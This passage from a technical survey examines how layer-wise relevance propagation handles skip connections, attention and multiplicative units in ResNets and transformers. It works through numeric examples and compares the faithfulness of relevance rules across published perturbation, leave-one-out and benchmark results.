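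The guarantee covers only branch totals. Suppose u = (100, −99) and v = (−99, 100), so both features of u + v equal 1, and suppose each of these features has a relevance of 1. LRP-0 gives u relevances of 100 and −99 and v relevances of −99 and 100, so each branch's total is 1. The factor is then 1 for both branches and leaves these relevances unchanged.

The rescaling step can also reverse signs. In the first example, v lowered the sum, but rescaling changed its relevance from −147.4 to 0.498. Sharing relevance by absolute size has the same fault, although rescaling affects a whole branch at once.

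On ViT-Base, an image transformer, Chefer and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0, compared with 41.9 for standard LRP carried back to the pixels. None of their ablations removed the rescaling, so these scores don't show how much it helped. When standard LRP was stopped at the last attention layer, it scored 19.6 without any rescaling. Their method also combines relevance with attention gradients, drops negative values and adds an identity matrix to each layer's map to represent the skip connections, so the final map doesn't conserve relevance even with the rescaling. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Chefer's group later found that leaving out the LRP relevances improved faithfulness in cross-attention layers, where one sequence attends to another.

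### Splitting relevance in ResNets

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues argued in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) that conventional LRP does not fully account for skip connections, because LRP defines a rule between two consecutive layers and a skip connection joins layers that are further apart. They accepted that the original rule works when the skip copies its input, but objected to it when the skip uses a linear projection to change the size of the activations. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks and uses both kinds of skip.

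I think this is a gap in the published procedures rather than in LRP itself. A projection is a linear layer, and Bach and colleagues' constraints on messages make sense in any network without loops, including those with connections that skip layers.

Otsuki and colleagues propose two ways to divide the relevance at an addition. Symmetric splitting gives each branch half. Ratio-based splitting divides it in proportion to |s| and |m|. For s = 3, m = −2 and a relevance of 1, the rules give:

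| Rule | Skip | Block |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 |
| Symmetric | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio-based | 0.6 | 0.4 |

All three conserve relevance, but only LRP-0 shows that the block lowered the sum. The rest of their method uses the z+ rule and starts from a predicted probability, so no input receives negative relevance. Its heatmaps for different classes may therefore become nearly identical, a risk that Sixt and colleagues found in products of non-negative matrices.

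They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The insertion score is the area under the prediction curve as pixels are added in order of relevance, and the deletion score is the area under the curve as pixels are removed in that order. The main measure is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Their method scored 0.545, compared with 0.371 for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, and 0.011 for conventional LRP. On a dataset of bird species, it scored 0.582, compared with 0.457 for the best alternative and 0.011 for conventional LRP.

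An ablation on ImageNet varied the splitting rule and whether skips that copy their input received any relevance:

| Splitting | Copying skips get relevance | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | no | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Symmetric | yes | 0.553 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| Ratio-based | no | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Ratio-based | yes | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

Versions that ignore identity skip connections still score 0.510, so ignoring them can't be why conventional LRP scored 0.011. Part of the gap may come from a final step that rounds the heatmap to eight levels. In a separate test, rounding raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510, nearly four times the gain from the best splitting design. Without rounding, that version scored barely higher than Grad-CAM.

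Otsuki and colleagues also checked conservation on 100 images, and the relevances added up to the predicted probability at all three depths. They checked the relevances before rounding, and rounding does not preserve the sum.

They suggest extending the method to transformers, where the residual stream is a long chain of additions and ratio-based splitting would depend on their order. Suppose the stream holds 3, a first block adds −2.9 and a second adds 1, so that the total and its relevance are both 1.1. Splitting the relevance backward one addition at a time gives the second block 1 and leaves 0.1 for the other two terms to share. Splitting all three terms at once gives the second block only 0.16. LRP-0 returns 3, −2.9 and 1 either way, because the intermediate sum cancels out of its fractions.

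Relative LRP (2025) also rescales the two branches, so researchers must still choose between accepting large signed shares and using a rule that alters them.

### Why attention counts relevance twice

An attention head adds up products in which both factors depend on the input. For each token j, it computes a weighted average of token vectors:

y_j = Σ_i p_ij · x_i

The weight p_ij is the softmax of a score q_ij, which compares the query of token j with the key of token i. (The usual value weights are left out here, because they form an ordinary linear layer.)

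Gradient × Input counts a plain product a·b twice, as it does in gated units. Multiplying both factors by k gives k²ab. The scores sum to the derivative of k²ab with respect to k at k = 1, which is 2ab.

In attention, softmax changes the size of the second count. Multiplying every token vector by k multiplies the scores by k², since each score is a product of a query and a key. Differentiating y_j with respect to k at k = 1 gives

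y_j + 2·Cov_j(q, x)

where Cov_j is the covariance between scores and token vectors across the tokens i, with the attention weights as probabilities. Multiplying by ∂f/∂y_j and adding up over j gives the conservation equation that Ali and colleagues proved in 2022:

Σ R(inputs) = Σ_j R(y_j) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(q, x) · ∂f/∂y_j

The first term comes from the vectors being averaged. The covariance appears twice because the queries and the keys each contribute one copy. The covariance is generally not zero, since the scores are computed from the same vectors that are averaged. Ali and colleagues conclude that the explanation over- or underrepresents some heads.

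The paper states the result under the assumption that the scores and the token vectors both have a mean of zero under every attention distribution. Taken literally, this would force every head output y_j to be zero, because y_j is the mean of the token vectors under those weights. The equation doesn't need the assumption. The general version in the appendix has two extra terms, and each equals the covariance without it.

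A head with one query and two tokens, A and B, shows the effect. Let the query be 1 and the keys ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0, which gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens' values are 4 and −4, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2. If this is the output to explain, the relevances are:

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Key of A | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 3 | −1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 5.30 |
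| Attention weights held constant | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.82 |

B's key is zero and gets no relevance under any of the rules. The covariance is 1.65, and Gradient × Input exceeds the output by exactly twice this amount.

### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues repair attention in the same way as layer normalisation, by detaching part of the computation. They treat the weights p_ij as constants, which turns the head into a linear layer without a bias:

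R(x_i) = Σ_j R(y_j) · x_i·p_ij / Σ_k x_k·p_kj

This conserves relevance exactly within the head, except where an output is zero. Queries and keys get no relevance, so a token can receive relevance for the information it supplies as a value, but not for directing attention to itself or another token.

In the example, setting the query to 0 would make the attention weights equal and lower the output from 2 to 0. The rule still gives the query no relevance, so the explanation may omit a word that determines which tokens the model attends to.

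In a complete network, relevance is conserved only if the surrounding layers also conserve it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that the small deviations Ali and colleagues attributed to biases could also come from activation functions, because their implementation had no LRP rule for those functions.

### Splitting relevance between values and weights

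AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends relevance through the weights as well. For O = AV, the product of attention weights A and values V, it first divides each output's relevance among the terms of the sum. It then splits each term's relevance equally between its two factors:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji·V_ip · R(O_jp) / (2·O_jp)

The formula for V_ip is the same, except that the sum runs over j. Both formulas include a small ε in the denominator. The 2 comes from a Taylor expansion of a·b at its current value, which gives two slope terms of ab each and a remainder of −ab. Dividing the remainder equally between the two factors leaves ab/2 for each.

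This step conserves relevance, except for what ε absorbs, and matches the rescaling that Chefer and colleagues had proposed for matrix products. They proved that LRP-0 assigns the full incoming relevance to each of the two factors, so their normalisation halves each factor's share.

The weights' half then has to pass through softmax. Achtibat and colleagues expand it at the current scores, which gives

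R(q_i) = q_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_k R(p_k))

for the scores of one query. Another equal split divides each score's relevance between the query and the key. The bias term that they accept for softmax absorbs relevance here. They count the absorbed part as preserved, following Bach and colleagues, who treated biases as extra neurons. Strict conservation among the inputs is possible if the bias's share is redistributed, but they report that most variants of this kind can be numerically unstable.

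The size of the bias's share follows from the equations above. Let R be the relevance arriving at the head and C the covariance term, with a multiplier in place of the derivative if the layers above use LRP rules. Ignoring ε, the totals that reach the inputs are:

| Rule | Values | Queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | R | 2C | R + 2C |
| Attention weights held constant | R | 0 | R |
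| AttnLRP | R/2 | C/2 | (R + C)/2 |

AttnLRP therefore conserves relevance among the inputs only if C equals R. If both tokens in the example had a value of 4, the output would be 4 for any attention weights, and C would be zero. AttnLRP would still give half the relevance to the weights, and the softmax bias would absorb that half, leaving the inputs with 2 out of 4. Holding the weights constant would pass on the full 4, as would Gradient × Input in this case.

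Sharper attention can also reduce the relevance of the query that caused it. Raising the key of A to ln 99 ≈ 4.60 gives weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and an output of 3.92. Setting the query to zero would now remove this entire output, but AttnLRP lowers the query's relevance from 0.41 to 0.09, because softmax is nearly flat at this point.

The softmax rule is also vulnerable to cancellation. Adding 10 to both scores in the original example leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but it changes the relevances of the two scores from 0.82 and 0 to 8.32 and −7.5, which still sum to 0.82. If the offset comes from a feature that both tokens share, these large opposite relevances propagate back to the tokens.

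*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) identifies two related weaknesses. Softmax gives uniform weights by default, so a rule can spread relevance over tokens that supplied no evidence. And when scores are large but similar, the slope at the current point may poorly predict the effect of removing an input.

### Two networks with the same function

The same 2025 paper raises a separate objection to the equal split. An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same function. AttnLRP's rule for products fails this test even without softmax.

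Take f = x1·x2·x3 with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24. A network can multiply the first two inputs first or the last two:

| Order | R(x1) | R(x2) | R(x3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

In the first network, x3 gets half of 24, and x1 and x2 share the other half. In the second, x1 gets the larger share. Each multiplication between an input and the output halves the relevance that reaches the input, and the grouping determines the number of multiplications.

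Linear attention, which leaves out softmax, has the same structure. Its output is a product of queries, keys and values, and software can compute it as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). Suppose the query is 2, two tokens have keys of 3 and 1, and their values are 4 and −6. The output is 2 · (12 − 6) = 12 in both cases, but the relevances differ:

| Order | Query | Keys | Values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (QKᵀ)V | 3 | 6, −3 | 12, −6 | 12 |
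| Q(KᵀV) | 6 | 6, −3 | 6, −3 | 12 |

The first order gives the values half of the total and the query a quarter, and the second reverses this.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* tested the effect on two small linear-attention networks that had identical weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Both classified shrunken MNIST digits with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's pixel attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79. Attributions from Integrated Gradients, which depend only on the function a network computes, had a correlation of 1.

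Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents regrouping them, so the experiment doesn't transfer directly. But the same problem can arise in the gated units of current language models. Treating a gated unit as SiLU(u)·v gives u and v half of the relevance each. If the software multiplies u, σ(u) and v in one step, AttnLRP's rule for longer products gives each factor a third. Since σ(u) passes its share to u, u ends up with two thirds.

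Conservation cannot rule out different attributions from two networks that compute the same function. Both attributions of x1·x2·x3 sum to 24, and both networks conserve relevance at every step. Conservation constrains the total relevance at each layer, but the layers themselves depend on how the function is implemented.

A symmetry requirement would settle this case by giving each of the three inputs a relevance of 8, since they play the same role in the function. AttnLRP's rule for longer products gives the same answer if the software treats the multiplication as a single operation. The 2025 paper suggests a similar approach for attention, propagating relevance through larger blocks at once, much as merging removes batch normalisation as a separate layer. It leaves the design of such a rule to future work.

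## Whether conserving relevance makes explanations more accurate

The rules for normalisation and attention bring the sum of the relevance scores closer to the output, but a correct sum doesn't show that the right inputs received the relevance. Multiplying every score by f(x) and dividing by the sum of the scores restores conservation, as long as that sum isn't zero. This rescaling keeps the inputs in the same order of importance if the multiplier is positive and reverses the order if it is negative. Judging accuracy therefore requires a test that doesn't rely on the sum.

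### Adding and removing inputs in order

Perturbation tests rank the inputs by relevance, then change them step by step and measure how the output changes. Ali and colleagues used two versions in 2022. The activation task replaces every token in a text with an "unknown" token, then restores the originals one at a time, most relevant first. If the ranking is good, the probability of the correct class rises quickly, which gives a large area under the activation curve (AUAC). The pruning task removes tokens in order of absolute relevance, smallest first. If the ranking is good, the model's raw scores barely change, which gives a small area under the curve of squared errors (AU-MSE).

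Other studies remove the inputs twice, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant, and measure the gap between the two curves. Achtibat and colleagues chose this version in 2024 as the more robust measure. They acknowledge two weaknesses of perturbation tests in general. A half-erased sentence is unlike the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange. The result also depends on what replaces the missing inputs.

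Some models hardly react to missing inputs. Nishankar and colleagues tried Faithfulness Correlation, which compares the relevance of masked regions with the change in output when they are masked. Across 118 combinations of model and method, the average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085. They call this noise because scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.23. An average over 100 images would have a standard error of about 0.023, so a few of the differences may be real. But the correlations are too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

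### Removing one input at a time

The leave-one-out score of an input is the model's output with the input present minus its output without it. Computing it takes one run of the model per input, which is too slow for routine use but feasible as a reference. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* computes it for BERT by masking single tokens, and notes that masking may produce inputs unlike the training data.

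Leave-one-out scores miss redundant evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and either word is enough to make the prediction positive, removing one changes little, so both score near zero. The scores overcount when inputs are multiplied. For f = x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), setting any factor to zero removes the whole output of 24, so the scores add up to 72. A conserving explanation's scores must add up to 24, so they could be proportional to the leave-one-out scores but not equal to them.

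For this reason, the paper uses correlation to compare patterns. But it first divides each explanation by its sum, and a negative sum reverses the sign of every score. A method that conserves relevance badly could get a poor correlation because of this reversal alone.

Leave-one-out scores and perturbation curves can also give conflicting results. On IMDB film reviews, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores gave a gap of 3.14 between the curves, less than half the 6.36 for AttnLRP. The curves are computed by removing many tokens together (in blocks of 16 on IMDB), so they measure combined effects that single removals miss.

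### Tasks with known evidence

In some tasks, a researcher can say in advance which input matters. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses 29,000 natural sentences in which a language model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the evidence for "are" is the subject, "keys". The output to be explained is the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. One measure, the mean reciprocal rank, gives a sentence 1 if the subject has the highest relevance, 1/2 if it has the second highest, and so on.

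The labels can be wrong. An earlier benchmark labeled the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. The method ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with corrected ones. The corrected labels come from a parser, which also makes mistakes. Even a correct label doesn't prove that the model used the labeled word, since other words, such as "both" or "many", can also signal a plural.

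For images, the known evidence is usually the outline of the object, so an explanation can lose points for correctly showing that the model relied on the background. The benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues included a dummy explanation, a fixed bright spot at the centre of every picture. It scored higher than every real method on two localisation measures because the objects were large and centred.

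Tied scores also cause a problem in the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking image segments, gives every pixel in a segment the same score. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), KernelSHAP led the pointing game with 0.961 because a hit required only one of the tied pixels to be on the object. It lost the lead when the test picked one of the tied pixels at random.

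### Repairing normalisation and attention separately

Ali and colleagues ran the first ablation of the transformer rules in 2022. They started from Gradient × Input and added the attention rule, the layer-normalisation rule or both. The table shows four of their nine datasets: film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), molecules that may bind to an enzyme (BACE) and digits in graph form (MNIST).

| Method | SST-2, AUAC | IMDB, AUAC | BACE, AUAC | MNIST, AUAC | SST-2, AU-MSE | BACE, AU-MSE | MNIST, AU-MSE |
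|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.324 | 3.97 | 1.95 | 69.82 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.646 | 0.942 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 18.06 |
| Attention rule | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.645 | 0.942 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 18.03 |
| Normalisation rule | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.947 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 17.55 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.948 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 17.49 |

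Using both rules gave the best results on all nine datasets and both measures. Most of the gain came from the normalisation rule, which accounted for 0.060 of the 0.061 improvement in AUAC on SST-2. The attention rule alone lowered AUAC on IMDB and BACE and raised the pruning error on three of the nine datasets.

The MNIST results give little support to the idea that conserving relevance makes explanations more accurate. The Gradient × Input sums were almost anticorrelated with the output, yet the method reached an AUAC of 0.942, and repairing both layers added only 0.006. The correlation is calculated across images, while AUAC depends on the order of the patches within an image, which can remain intact even when the total is wrong.

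Losing relevance changes how the inputs rank only if some paths lose a larger share than others. Suppose two words each contribute 5 to an output of 10. If both paths lose 90% of their relevance, the words still tie at 0.5. If only one path loses 90%, the scores are 5 and 0.5. In many transformers, the residual connection bypasses the normalisation layer, so Gradient × Input loses relevance inside the block but not along the residual connection. This uneven loss could explain why the normalisation rule helped.

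The ablation can't confirm this, because detaching the divisor also changes individual scores. In the earlier example of a token with four features, it reversed the sign of the last feature's score. The gain in AUAC may come from the better total along each path or from these changes to individual scores.

### Two attention rules on the same tests

AttnLRP offers a more direct test because it conserves less relevance than treating attention weights as constants. Constant weights pass all the relevance to the values, whereas AttnLRP's softmax rule leaves part of it with a hidden bias. In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, the explanation kept 0.82 of the relevance with constant weights and 0.29 with AttnLRP's softmax rule.

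If better conservation meant better accuracy, constant weights should win. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | Model | Constant weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between curves, IMDB | LLaMA 2 7B | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Gap between curves, Wikipedia | LLaMA 2 7B | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Top token lies in the answer | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Top token lies in the answer | Flan-T5-XL | 0.91 | 0.94 |
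| Reciprocal rank of the subject | BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| Reciprocal rank of the subject | GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 |
| Reciprocal rank of the subject | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.622 | 0.764 |
| Gap between curves, SST | BERT-base | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gap between curves, IMDB | BERT-base | 6.75 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out correlation, SST | BERT-base | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Leave-one-out correlation, IMDB | BERT-base | 0.26 | 0.25 |

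The first four rows come from Achtibat and colleagues (2024), the next three from *A Close Look* (2025), and the last four from *When LRP Diverges* (2025). The rule that conserves less relevance often scores better, but not in every row.

Achtibat and colleagues link the large gap on Mixtral to its expert layers and gated units. Mixtral sends each token through a few of several "expert" networks, and a softmax sets how much each expert counts. Attention probably isn't the cause, since they found only a small gap on Flan-T5-XL, which has standard attention layers. The task was answering questions about a text, with the marked answer as the known evidence, though they admit that a model doesn't rely solely on the marked words.

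On the verb task, AttnLRP did better on both sizes of BERT and Llama 3, while constant weights did better on both sizes of GPT-2. *A Close Look* has no explanation for this difference, even though the architectures share most of their components. ALTI-Logit scored 0.852 on GPT-2 XL, ahead of both rules, although its token scores leave out the feed-forward layers' contributions. On BERT-base, the magnitude of the gradient scored 0.718, also ahead of both LRP rules, although it isn't designed to add up to the output. Gradient × Input did no better than chance on GPT-2 small.

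### Blocking relevance at the softmax

*When LRP Diverges* also switched rules one layer at a time. Starting from AttnLRP on a 12-layer BERT, it blocked the softmax path in selected layers and sent all their relevance through the values:

| Layers with the softmax path blocked | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
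| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 10–12 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 6.72 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

The paper concludes that blocking helps most in the middle and later layers. For late layers, the leave-one-out correlation supports this only on SST. On IMDB, blocking layers 10 to 12 lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21, although the gap between the curves improved. Blocking any single layer from 7 to 9 raised the correlation slightly on both datasets.

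It is surprising that blocking helps, because removing a word changes the model's attention weights, and leave-one-out scores include the effect of that change. Blocking leaves out this effect but still agrees better with those scores on SST. *When LRP Diverges* attributes this to the softmax rule, which uses the slope at the current attention scores and can badly misestimate the effect of removing a word completely. On this reading, attention weights matter in these layers, but passing no relevance through them is more accurate than passing the relevance AttnLRP assigns.

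Blocking the path also gives the values all of the head's relevance instead of half, so words that act through attention gain weight relative to those that act through the residual connection. That alone could change the correlation. A third rule would separate the two effects by giving the values half the relevance, as AttnLRP does, and discarding the other half. If its correlation matched AttnLRP's, the gain would come from the larger share for the values; if it matched that of constant weights, the gain would come from dropping the softmax rule.

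### Changing the shares but not the sum

None of these studies varies conservation alone. Several comparisons change how a rule divides relevance while leaving conservation about the same, and they show large differences in accuracy.

In 2024 Achtibat and colleagues replaced LRP-ε with LRP-γ on the linear layers of ViT-B/16, while treating the attention weights as constants. The gap between the perturbation curves rose from 2.53 to 6.06. Both rules conserve relevance apart from biases and ε, so the gap probably grew because LRP-γ reduces noise. Also switching to AttnLRP's attention rules increased the gap by only another 0.13.

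*Playing the Network Backward* changes the shares with a single parameter, the temperature. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players, one for each sign, decide where relevance goes next. At a temperature of 1, the game reproduces LRP-αβ. Lower temperatures give the largest contributions a larger share. Two positive contributions of 3 and 1 get shares of 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 1, and 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 0.5. The shares sum to 1 at both temperatures. On ViT-B/16, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the proportion of relevance inside the object's outline from 0.461 to 0.723.

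Better localisation came at a cost, as the results on 565 test photographs show (the sensitivity scores cover a random subset of 200):

| Method | Relevance inside the object | Pixel flipping | Sensitivity to small input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-αβ (temperature 1) | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Game version tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

Pixel flipping measures the area under the output curve as the most relevant 20% of the image is removed. Lower is better, as it is for sensitivity. The tuned version has a temperature of 0.4 and also adjusts the attention scores and ε. Tuning the game for faithfulness instead improved its pixel-flipping score to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. The best method by localisation is therefore different from the best by pixel flipping.

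Scores that add up correctly can still be inaccurate. Integrated Gradients scores, by design, add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on a baseline. But in *When LRP Diverges*, their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB. On IMDB, removing the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest hurt the output less than removing those it ranked lowest. A poor choice of baseline might contribute to these results.

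Nishankar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in image transformers when they compared explanations with Shapley values, which they estimated over image segments for 50 images. On Swin-T, the rank correlation with these values was 0.528 for HiLRP, 0.515 for Grad-CAM, which doesn't conserve relevance, and 0.192 for Integrated Gradients, which does. HiLRP clearly outperformed Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT-B2, where the correlations were 0.417 and 0.077. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, so we can't tell from it whether HiLRP's repairs to conservation improved the agreement.

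### A layer-by-layer check

Conservation is still useful for finding faults in the software. HiLRP's code records the sum of relevance after each stage of the network and divides it by the explained score. A fuller check records three numbers at every layer:

- the signed sum of the relevances
- their absolute sum
- the unassigned relevance, meaning everything that biases, ε and the softmax rule have absorbed between the output and this layer

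The signed sum and the unassigned relevance should add up to the output at every layer, apart from rounding. For the worked network with a bias of 1 on h1, the record at (1, 1) is:

| Layer | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Unassigned | Signed sum + unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Hidden | 3.1 | 8.9 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Input | 0.1 | 29.5 | 3 | 3.1 |

The signed sum alone would suggest that the last step lost nearly all the relevance. The unassigned column shows that the bias holds it.

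The relevance sum at a given depth must cover every path through the network at that depth. In a transformer, this sum is easiest to measure in the residual stream between two blocks, over all tokens. Inside a block, the sum must also include the relevance on the skip connection. If the software computes LRP as a modified Gradient × Input, the relevance of a bias is its value times its modified gradient. The relevance absorbed by a softmax is the relevance of the weights it outputs minus the relevance of the scores it takes as input.

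Different readings point to different faults:

| Reading | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The signed sum falls to almost zero at a normalisation layer | The software still differentiates the divisor |
| The signed sum overshoots at attention or a gated unit, and the total no longer matches | Both factors of a product receive the full relevance |
| The total stops matching at an activation function | The software uses the ordinary slope instead of the identity rule |
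| The signed sum changes, but the total still matches | Biases, ε or the softmax rule absorb relevance |
| The signed sum is steady, but the absolute sum jumps | Positive and negative contributions cancel |
| All the totals match, but removing inputs contradicts the scores | The rule divides the relevance badly, or the inputs are redundant |

Only the first three readings indicate a software error. A jump in the absolute sum may instead occur because a layer stores opposing copies of the same feature. If each token's signed total stays similar across the jump, the cancellation is probably harmless for a token heatmap.

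The last reading requires an intervention. A practical one is to remove the highest-scoring inputs, first singly and then together, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random inputs. Removing them together exposes redundant evidence. Repeating the test with a different replacement, such as another plausible word instead of an "unknown" token, shows whether the result depends on a strange input. The signs and order of the relevance scores matter more than their sizes, which predict the effect of removal poorly. In the original worked network, for example, x1 has a relevance of 14.8 but a removal effect of 8.8.

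A word with a low relevance score can still have a large effect on the output if it changes the attention weights. To check for this, the user can remove the word again with the attention weights frozen at their original values. If the effect disappears, the word acted through the weights, and a rule that treats them as constant could not have captured its effect.

In 2024 Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain why the language model Phi-1.5 outputs "Arctic" as the place where ice bears live. AttnLRP identified a neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets, the model's output placed the bears in a candy store. The amplified neuron alone might have caused that change. To test whether AttnLRP had ranked the "cold" neuron correctly, they could have switched off only that neuron and compared the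 effect with that of switching off equally active neurons of low relevance.
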